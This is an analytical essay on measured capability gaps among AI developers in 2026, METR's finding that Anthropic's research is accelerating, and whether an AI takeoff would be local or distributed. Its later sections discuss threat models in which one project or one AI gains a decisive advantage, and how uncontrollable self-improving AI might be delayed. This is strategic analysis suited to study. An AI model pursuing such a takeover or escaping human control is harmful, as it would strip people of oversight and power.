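A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can get comparable ratings even if they took few of the same tests. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. Models at 190 and 200 are also 10 points apart, but they should score 98% and 99%, so the test hardly separates them.

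An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, adds internal tests, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

An analyst can express a gap in months by looking up how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current score, or by dividing the gap in points by the leader's monthly gain. A 10-point gap equals eight months if the leader gains 15 points a year, but only about four if it gains 29.

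### The gaps in 2026

The leading American developers overtake one another too often for any of them to have a long public lead. In July 2026 some staff at Google DeepMind blamed burnout on feeling one step behind competitors, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). An employee who had worked on training said Google had neglected AI agents that write software while it defended its search business against ChatGPT.

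Ten weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 12 points above Google's next-best model. On a test of agents using a computer's command line, it scored 57%, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra and about 4% for the previous Gemini Pro model. Google seems to have been behind because of its priorities, since it caught up soon after changing them.

Google took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on October 28 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored nine points above Argon (Artificial Analysis, October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

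Such changes suggest that public leads are shorter than the time between a developer's major releases, which in late 2026 is weeks or a few months. They don't prove that the developers are equally advanced. A developer that was always a month ahead but released a model only every three months would still lose first place to rivals between its releases.

Results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 are similar. The test puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models,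 according to his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Changing the setup moved Astra's score by 30 points, over three times the gap between the two developers' scores. Both developers' scores had risen from almost nothing to more than 70% within the same eight months, so neither had the necessary abilities to itself for long.

The gap between these developers and the rest is larger. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The open-weight figure is lower partly because it includes American models such as Meta's Llama. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese,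 so the two comparisons now largely measure the same gap.

In April 2026 Epoch AI still found a roughly constant lag for open models and thought the gap between China and the United States had not changed much either. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, had recently said that the gap between the two countries might be widening.

By June, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had a model, GLM-5.2, that Artificial Analysis placed alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that cost about a fifth as much to run. Axios concluded that the American lead was shrinking, but one model's rank is weak evidence of a trend, particularly as GPT-5.5 was not the strongest American model. On a ranking of web development, GLM-5.2 came second to Anthropic's Fable, which Anthropic had withdrawn two weeks earlier because of export controls. That left GLM-5.2 as the best available model for that work. The withdrawal closed the gap between available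 models but did not reduce what Anthropic could build.

A follower can also rank highly without much capability of its own. The Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, a system that switches between other companies' public models, and said it could match Anthropic's Mythos. If those companies stopped selling access, Fugu Ultra would lose most of this ability.

### Models that outsiders can't test

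Public rankings compare release dates, but a local takeoff would depend on what each project has in-house. The true lag equals the public lag plus the time the leader holds its model back before release, minus the time the follower holds back its own. Suppose a follower releases a model three months after the leader releases its equivalent. If the leader had held its model back for four months and the follower for one, the follower was six months behind.

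Comparing only released models may understate what Chinese developers can do. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that they might well have very good models that they keep private.

METR's examination of Anthropic gives a rare view of a developer's unreleased models, with some of their AECI scores plotted beside those of the public models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at its usual rate, but that argument fails once the internal models are included.

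dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph in several ways and noticed that two internal models had the same dates as public ones. The internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. dprkay took them to be other versions of the same underlying models. If that is right, Anthropic's unreleased versions were only slightly ahead at those two times. The graph doesn't rule out a larger private lead at other times, and it has no internal models from OpenAI or Google.

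### Computing power or ideas

In an April essay, Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Each route would have to help that developer much more than it helps the leaders, because an advantage they share leaves the gap unchanged.

Epoch AI doubted that developers with less computing power could catch up by inventing better methods. They have more reason to try unusual ones, because they lose less when a training run fails, and DeepSeek has found several good ones. But testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of it, developed modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models. Copying helps richer and poorer developers alike, and distillation would probably close only part of the gap.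 Epoch AI concluded that the poorer developers probably couldn't compete at the frontier, but it didn't rule out that they could.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence on the other side. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek came close to o1 four months later with perhaps a tenth of the computing power. However, R1 was much weaker on factual questions. Large savings were also probably still easy to find, because o1 was OpenAI's first attempt at a new kind of model. And it is easier to match a model the leader has already released than to match its next one.

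To see whether computing power alone could explain the measured lag, suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power but learns every idea at the same moment as the leader. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year, and the computing power behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly 25-fold a year. At that rate, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 8.6 months, or in about four months if distillation reduces its disadvantage from tenfold to threefold.

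| What separates the follower from the leader | Total disadvantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the computing power, partly offset by distillation | 3 times | 4.1 months |
| A tenth of the computing power | 10 times | 8.6 months |
| A tenth of the computing power, and ideas that arrive six months late | 24 times | 12 months |
| A tenth of the computing power, and ideas that arrive a year late | 60 times | 15 months |

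Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese developers falls between the first two rows, so the hardware gap could explain the whole lag even if the leaders had no secret insights. If ideas took a year to leak, as they did in Mansfield's survey of manufacturers, the lag should be about twice as long, unless the followers made up the difference with their own discoveries.

The inputs are rough, and the hardware gap may have been smaller than tenfold for part of the period. Followers may also be further behind in general than their test scores suggest. Still, the numbers support the view that Chinese developers are behind mainly because they have fewer chips. Epoch AI expects this gap to persist for the next two or three years, because American companies are building very large data centres while export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. It is less sure about later years,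 since Chinese developers can rent or smuggle chips and China may learn to make better ones.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of training computation have usually been too high. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

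Kaplan and Epoch AI can both be right, because Kaplan was explaining growth over time and Epoch AI was explaining differences between developers. If two developers use the same improving methods, and each has a fixed amount of hardware but one has ten times as much as the other, then better methods account for all their progress and hardware accounts for the whole gap between them. Kaplan's remark about research also links methods to hardware, since a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements.

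His figure for training does change what a follower needs. If a developer used 4 × 10^24 operations to train a model in January 2025 and increased that 4.1-fold a year, it would reach 10^26 in the spring of 2027, which is as large as the training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If its models were still clearly worse, the size of the run could not be the reason. The most likely explanations would be knowledge, data and the number of experiments each side could run.

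backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew a worrying conclusion from this: that developers without huge clusters, which no agreement would monitor, might soon be able to build dangerous models if they knew the methods. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had described only most of the year's models. Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

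If AI-assisted research were producing gains that stay with one developer, that developer should be speeding up while its rivals are not. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on whether one developer is speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

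METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's AECI scores from before October 2025 and another to those from after it. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on this and its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably contributed when it began. But METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AI could not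 yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026) worked this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

- Capability grows through both better algorithms and more computing power. If algorithms normally provide half to two thirds of the growth and only they speed up, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.
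- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra guessed that AI was now making researchers about ten times as productive.

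Some staff estimates in Anthropic's internal polls went as high as twelve times. METR gave these estimates little weight because the respondents had not thought about the question for long.

By the same reasoning, a rival could keep up if it had more computing power for experiments. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, a rival with four times the computing power finds improvements twice as fast with the same staff. To match that gain with AI alone, Anthropic would have to make its researchers four times as productive. A lead in automated research is therefore a smaller advantage against a rival with much more computing power, at least while experiments limit the pace.

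Outsiders can't check most of the case for the doubling. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked full access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

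A rival could use details like these, but Anthropic would have the same reason to redact them whether it led by two months or two years.

### Anthropic's threshold and Google's contrary report

Anthropic's account of its pace changed during the autumn. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

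In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. METR used that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the twofold threshold by July 15.

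In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Its statement is therefore partly a forecast, whereas METR described what had happened up to October.

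Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) says in its headings that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, and that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Decrypt also reported that Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon was above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

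Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, on November 29 called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The remark and the report could both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a large and growing share of the work while overall progress continues at the same pace. Google may also have sped up in the weeks between the two statements. An interview is weaker evidence than a safety report backed by measurements, so Google had probably seen no large acceleration by October and may have seen some since.

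A Google model took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, although METR's and Google's findings, taken at face value, imply that there should have been a large gap between Google and Anthropic by then. Suppose the two developers were level in October 2025, and Anthropic then doubled its pace while Google kept to its old one. By October 2026 Anthropic would have made two years of progress at the old rate and Google only one, so Google would be a year behind.

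Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic started from further back. METR warned that Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in earlier years could have inflated METR's estimate of the acceleration, which falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR said the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration never happened, while a difference in tuning would mean that public tests make Anthropic's rivals look closer than they are.

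Google's extra hardware probably explains some of it too, as the company said of Argon. A large private lead at Anthropic could also have produced this result, but the two unreleased models that dprkay examined were only about three weeks ahead of the public ones. For the year to October 2026, there is fairly good evidence that AI sped up research at one developer, but little sign that this put it far ahead of the others.

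### Telling a private gain from a shared one

Reasoning models left a clear record of how a gain spreads. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the main phase of training, before any reinforcement learning, so a lower loss is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures that Kaplan published for several models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
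|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

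OpenAI gained 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 by training the model to reason, with no improvement in the loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so in this case the new method helped more than a stronger underlying model. Anthropic followed within months, gaining 7 points from Claude 3.6 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with almost the same loss. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, was Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode.

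According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all the major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. OpenAI discovered this method, which was private at first but became widely used by other developers in less than a year.

A gain that stayed private would look different in several ways:

| What to compare | If the gain stays private | If the gain spreads |
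|---|---|---|
| Rates of improvement | The leader speeds up and its rivals don't | Rivals speed up a few months after the leader |
| Models trained with equal computing power | The leader's are better, by a growing margin | They are about equally good |
| Rivals after the leader releases a model | They improve at their usual rate | They improve unusually quickly |
| The leader's unreleased and public models | The gap grows | The gap stays about the same |

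None of these comparisons is decisive alone. Rivals may all speed up at once because each has automated its own research, without learning from the others. The leader's advantage would then come from how good its AI is at research, and rivals could match it only by building equally good AI. A wider gap between unreleased and public models might only mean that safety tests were taking longer.

Comparing models that used equal computing power would be the best test of whether a developer has a private insight, because it rules out the main competing explanation, that the better model used more computing power. It is also the hardest test to carry out, since developers rarely disclose how much they use. Even Kaplan gave only an upper limit for most of Anthropic's models, not a figure for each one.

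Developers have begun to publish a little more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's history of pretraining losses in November, and Kaplan responded by releasing Anthropic's. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. If only one curve became steeper, that would suggest a private gain in pretraining, though it could also mean that company had bought more chips. Pretraining losses wouldn't reveal insights about reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Anthropic therefore plans to track several measures, including overall capability and how much AI accelerates its research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

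Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic intends to give evaluators from several organisations long-term access to its internal data. METR has examined the pace of research in this depth only at Anthropic. Similar access to OpenAI and Google DeepMind would let evaluators see whether the three companies sped up at the same time, and whether one got more than the others from the same amount of computing power.

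## When a lead in insight would make takeoff local

Even if evaluators found that one developer was improving much faster than its rivals because it had a method they lacked, the takeoff might still be distributed. For it to be local, the developer would have to turn its method into an overwhelming advantage before anyone else learned or rediscovered it, and that depends on several things besides secrecy.

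### Two scenarios at opposite extremes

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky listed what would have to be true for a takeoff to be as local as possible and what would make it as distributed as possible. The table pairs the two lists and marks the conditions that concern the spread of insight.

| Condition | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely distributed takeoff | Concerns the spread of insight? |
|---|---|---|---|
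| Compatibility of designs | An AI can relearn a lesson from raw data more easily than it can take the lesson from another AI | Good techniques drive out most alternatives, and AIs trade knowledge, code and algorithms | Yes |
| Publication | Leading projects keep most of their research private | Academics publish, and projects sell most of what they invent | Yes |
| Number of projects | A few leading ones | Very many | Partly |
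| Source of improvements | One AI starts to improve itself explosively because of a basic algorithm that nobody else has | Most improvements to any AI come from the rest of the world | Yes |
| Scaling | The AI can spread over more and more hardware and still pursue one set of goals | A large AI has to split into parts with their own goals | No |
| Size of leads | A late spike in capability turns a lead of days into a technological gulf | When one project can solve 90% of a hard problem, another can already solve 88% | No |
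| Treatment of rivals | The leader can shut down or restrict them | Leaders leave them alone, and they catch up cheaply | Partly |

The number of projects matters to the spread of insight because more projects have more chances to discover the same thing. It also matters because each project can have more hardware when there are a few large projects than when there are many small ones.

Yudkowsky warned that secrecy and a local takeoff need not go together. Takeoff could be local even if everyone published everything, because one project had far more hardware and an AI that could use it well. It could also be distributed without any publishing if ten projects found the same methods independently.

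In 2026, leading developers have similar designs, which favours a distributed takeoff, but they are few and keep most of their methods private. Each also runs many copies of one model. These copies start with the same goals, so they are closer to Yudkowsky's single system than to an AI that has split into competing parts. Nobody has yet seen whether a late spike in capability would greatly widen a lead.

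Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario mainly because he expected very large returns when an AI used its intelligence to improve itself. A lesser reason was that he expected AI designs to be incompatible with each other. The open-source chess programs that moved him towards the distributed view weakened only the lesser reason and had no bearing on how large the returns would be.

### When the leader needs very little time

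If an insight brings large enough gains, keeping it secret hardly matters. Yudkowsky's extreme example is a trick that gives a project superintelligence within five seconds. He allowed one possible exception, that any sufficiently large mind might have to split into conflicting parts.

The limiting case helps in judging less extreme ones. Suppose an insight takes six months on average to leak and, if it didn't leak, rivals would collectively take six months on average to discover it independently. The table gives the chance that the insight is still private when its owner has finished exploiting it.

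| Time the owner needs | With ordinary leaks | With no leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One week | 93% | 96% |
| Three months | 37% | 61% |
| One year | 2% | 14% |

Secrecy makes the most difference here when the owner needs about four months. If the owner needs much less time, secrecy is unnecessary, and if it needs much more, somebody else will probably find the insight anyway. A small team like the one Byrnes imagines might need up to a year, so its insight would have to be one that hardly anyone else was close to finding.

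### How a few months could count for thirty years

Even a project far ahead in AI may not be able to dominate the world. Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest quotes Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires advantages great enough for "complete world domination". A project could have AI a hundred times as capable as anyone else's but lack the factories or weapons to achieve this. Two rivals might also have a decisive strategic advantage at the same time. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 post gave the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other.

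Kokotajlo argued in a post that a short lead could be decisive if progress was fast enough. He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He was fairly confident that, at several points in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier.

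No state ever got thirty years ahead, because technology crossed borders much sooner. Britain failed to keep its industrial methods at home, despite laws like the one Slater broke. But if progress ran 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, thirty years' worth would take three years, and at 100 times as fast it would take less than four months. Kokotajlo thought a company could keep its secrets for that long, since the people and institutions that leak them would not speed up nearly as much. Even in a gradual takeoff of the kind Christiano expected, he saw at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would become able to take over the world.

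The mistake that Kokotajlo found in 2021 was his assumption that a lead would stay the same length in months while everyone sped up. It doesn't affect the part of this argument about how much a lead of a given length would be worth. When a reviewer said that the post's central claim had survived, Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage. But he thought the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to stay far enough ahead.

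The average Chinese lag measured in 2026 was seven months. For a lead that long to be worth thirty years of the Industrial Revolution, technology would have to advance about 50 times as fast as it did then. For the gaps of three months and three weeks also measured in 2026, it would have to advance 120 times and over 500 times as fast, respectively. Weapons and industry would have to speed up this much, as well as AI models. Anthropic's twofold acceleration concerns well-specified tasks for AI, so it is weak evidence of how fast armies or factories would improve.

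### Objections about supplies and size

Several readers doubted the comparison with Germany. One argued that the Germany of 1939 needed more fuel, steel and munitions than the world of 1910 could supply, so its tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo first answered that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, then conceded that the reader might be right. The same reader pointed out that American forces in Afghanistan had roughly a thirty-year technological advantage and were still defeated politically.

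The objection applies to AI as well, since a superintelligent AI might design a better chip in a day, but someone would still have to make it. Another reader compared this with the age of battleships, when a new design gave its inventor little lasting advantage because every country with good shipyards could switch to it. Britain's HMS Dreadnought made older battleships, including Britain's own, obsolete in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. On this view, a lasting lead is more likely to come from having the chips and factories to use an idea than from having the idea.

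Another criticism was that Kokotajlo's figure of thirty years applied to great powers, which already had a large share of the world's resources. A project spending a billion dollars a year would have to double in size about seventeen times to match the world economy. AI companies have grown since then, but Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate would still have to double about eleven times to match world output. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide, because Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of its income and ruled the country within about three years. But Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, so his own force's advantage was much smaller than the comparison suggests.

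Kokotajlo's readers also disagreed about whether copying would speed up. One thought that a slower team that stole the leader's source code might need more than a few months to learn to use it well, whereas thirty years was plenty during the Industrial Revolution. Another expected automated testing to speed up this learning too, unless engineers first had to develop an intuition for the new designs. If the second reader is right, a theft would help the follower about as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one.

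### Whether the rest of the world could combine

An AI project that is ahead of each rival may still be behind all of them combined. Christiano expected that the rest of the world wouldn't need a special alliance against it, because firms would keep trading with one another.

A simple calculation illustrates Kokotajlo's reply that such a large group would leak discoveries to the leader. If each of 100 organisations had a 5% chance of leaking a discovery in a given year, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them did, compared with 5% for a leader working alone.

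He also observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the most powerful one if they joined forces, but they seldom try. He expected AI projects to form two or three alliances of almost equal strength. He would count an alliance united enough to keep secrets as another project, which might gain a decisive advantage of its own.

Despite the asymmetry in leaks, a coalition could hold a leader back by refusing to sell it chips, machines or raw materials, which doesn't require thousands of people to keep a secret. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. A leader could read everything ASML's customers published and still be unable to build one of these machines quickly.

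### Whether one country could outgrow the world

In the comments on his essay for Forethought, Davidson argued that if an AI company with a six-month lead demanded most of the profits from an improved machine, ASML could wait for the company's rivals to catch up and deal with them instead. The AI company could try to build its own machines, but even ASML needed many years of output from its suppliers to equip its factories.

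The essay asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage by economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. In its simplest model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Take two countries that don't trade, one twice as large as the other, and set k so that the larger would reach infinite output after 20 years. It is three times as large as the other after 10 years and 11 times as large after 18. Real growth would hit some limit before it became infinite, but by then the smaller country might hardly matter.

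This result changes if the smaller countries trade with each other, because they then grow like one large economy. A country can then outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70% of world output. That is roughly the share it would have if the ratio of its output to everyone else's rose from 1:3 to 8:3.

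The leading country would also have to stop its technology from spreading. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by, for example, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. The robots and much of the know-how would then be in Germany. Davidson concluded tentatively that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent this spread. A government might be unwilling to make its own people temporarily poorer to do this, though a small group that had seized power might be willing.

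One company would find it harder still. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would need nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world. If it had nine months before its rivals caught up, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson expected the first doublings after AGI to take about a year each. He later thought a faster pace was more plausible, because better software might improve AI a great deal before industrial growth began.

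The commenter who argued that leaks happen at a human pace thought these obstacles would matter much less after such a burst of software progress. Davidson agreed that a lead could then be enormous. He estimated that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would equal about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly.

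This estimate rests on demanding assumptions. A millionfold gain in six months means doubling about every nine days. By the estimates used earlier for the Chinese lag, effective compute recently grew about 25-fold a year, or fivefold in six months, so progress would have to be almost nine times as fast, measured in doublings. The follower would also have to stay six months behind throughout. If its lag shrank to three weeks as progress sped up, the gap would still be about fivefold.

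Davidson and the commenter disagreed about whether the lag would shrink. Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, when someone copying a product can take it apart and has a description of what it does. The commenter agreed that copying might become almost as fast as invention if both sides had superintelligent AI, but said a country six months behind wouldn't have it yet. By the time that country had copied a product, the commenter argued, the leader would be selling something better. Davidson replied that the country might rent the leader's AI, particularly if several American companies were competing to sell it.

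The commenter tried to show that even a small country could win with an example in which Israel is six months ahead and has 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States has more than ten times Israel's share. The commenter then withdrew the example, reasoning that the United States would use its extra hardware to catch up quickly. So even someone who expects insights to produce a huge lead accepted that a large enough disadvantage in computing power could cancel it.

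### A few developers pulling away together

Takeoff could also be local to a group of developers. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Amodei has said the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that China usually trails them by six to twelve months at most. If ideas spread faster within the leading group than beyond it, the group could move far ahead of everyone else while its members stay close to one another.

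At the leak rates used earlier, ideas would take four months on average to spread among the leaders and a year to reach outsiders. Small leads within the leading group would then close unless capability doubled faster than every 1.4 months. Outsiders would start to fall behind once capability doubled faster than every 4.2 months. For any doubling time between these two figures, the leaders would stay together and leave everyone else behind. The exact figures depend on the model's invented inputs, but such a range exists whenever leaders learn from one another faster than outsiders learn from them.

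Computing power could separate the same two groups. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research, and that it will become more valuable as AI improves, because more chips will run more AI researchers and experiments.

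Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies had equal shares of American computing power, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project with all of China's. The United States could then have a large lead without any American company having a comfortable one.

Davidson thought a group of countries was more likely than any single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and they have begun restricting exports of AI chips. Members might worry that a majority of the group would later outgrow the minority. Among 100 equal members, 51 could leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of those 51 could leave the other 25 behind. Davidson thought a shared ideology, or a government able to keep its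 own citizens together, could prevent this.

### How a waiting period could change the outcome

Yudkowsky thought the line between a local and a distributed takeoff might be narrow enough for policy to determine which one happened. The policy he had in mind would give a careful project enough money, hardware and talent to stay ahead of less careful ones. If algorithms mattered more than hardware, the project would most need the best researchers; otherwise, it would most need computing power. But he expected the project to delay some kinds of self-improvement so it could check them first, which he called "a significant handicap over less restrained competitors".

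*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a similar delay for every leading developer, through legal "speed limits" to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

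If all the leading developers followed the same rule, the leader would finish its wait first, so its lead in days would stay the same, but that lead would give it less of an advantage. Suppose that each new model is twice as capable as the last, that building it takes 30 days with the previous model's help, and that a developer makes no progress while it waits. The table compares the leader with a rival three weeks behind.

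| Waiting period | Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 1.62 times |
| 14 days | 44 days | 1.39 times |
| 60 days | 90 days | 1.18 times |
| 90 days | 120 days | 1.13 times |

The real effect would be smaller, because developers could keep doing research with older models. But a longer interval between models would give rivals more time to learn how the leader had built the last one.

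Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to commercial pressure. If a developer with a three-week lead waited 14 days after each model and its rivals did not wait, it would lose the lead by the second model. If it waited 60 days, it would lose the lead on the first.

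Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. He calculates that if AI became uncontrollable after six more generations, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay this by only 84 days.

A foreign rival could ignore an American law that makes developers wait between models. Suppose American developers are six doublings of capability ahead, and each further doubling takes them 30 days of work plus a 60-day wait. A rival that doubles its capability every 30 days without waiting would catch up in about nine months. But if the rival has so few chips that each doubling takes 90 days, the gap stays the same.

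Parrack therefore thinks the United States can slow down, provided it keeps its advantage in computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees that slowing down at home would be enough. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. The two arguments are compatible, since a lead in computing power might be enough for a short delay but not for one of many years.

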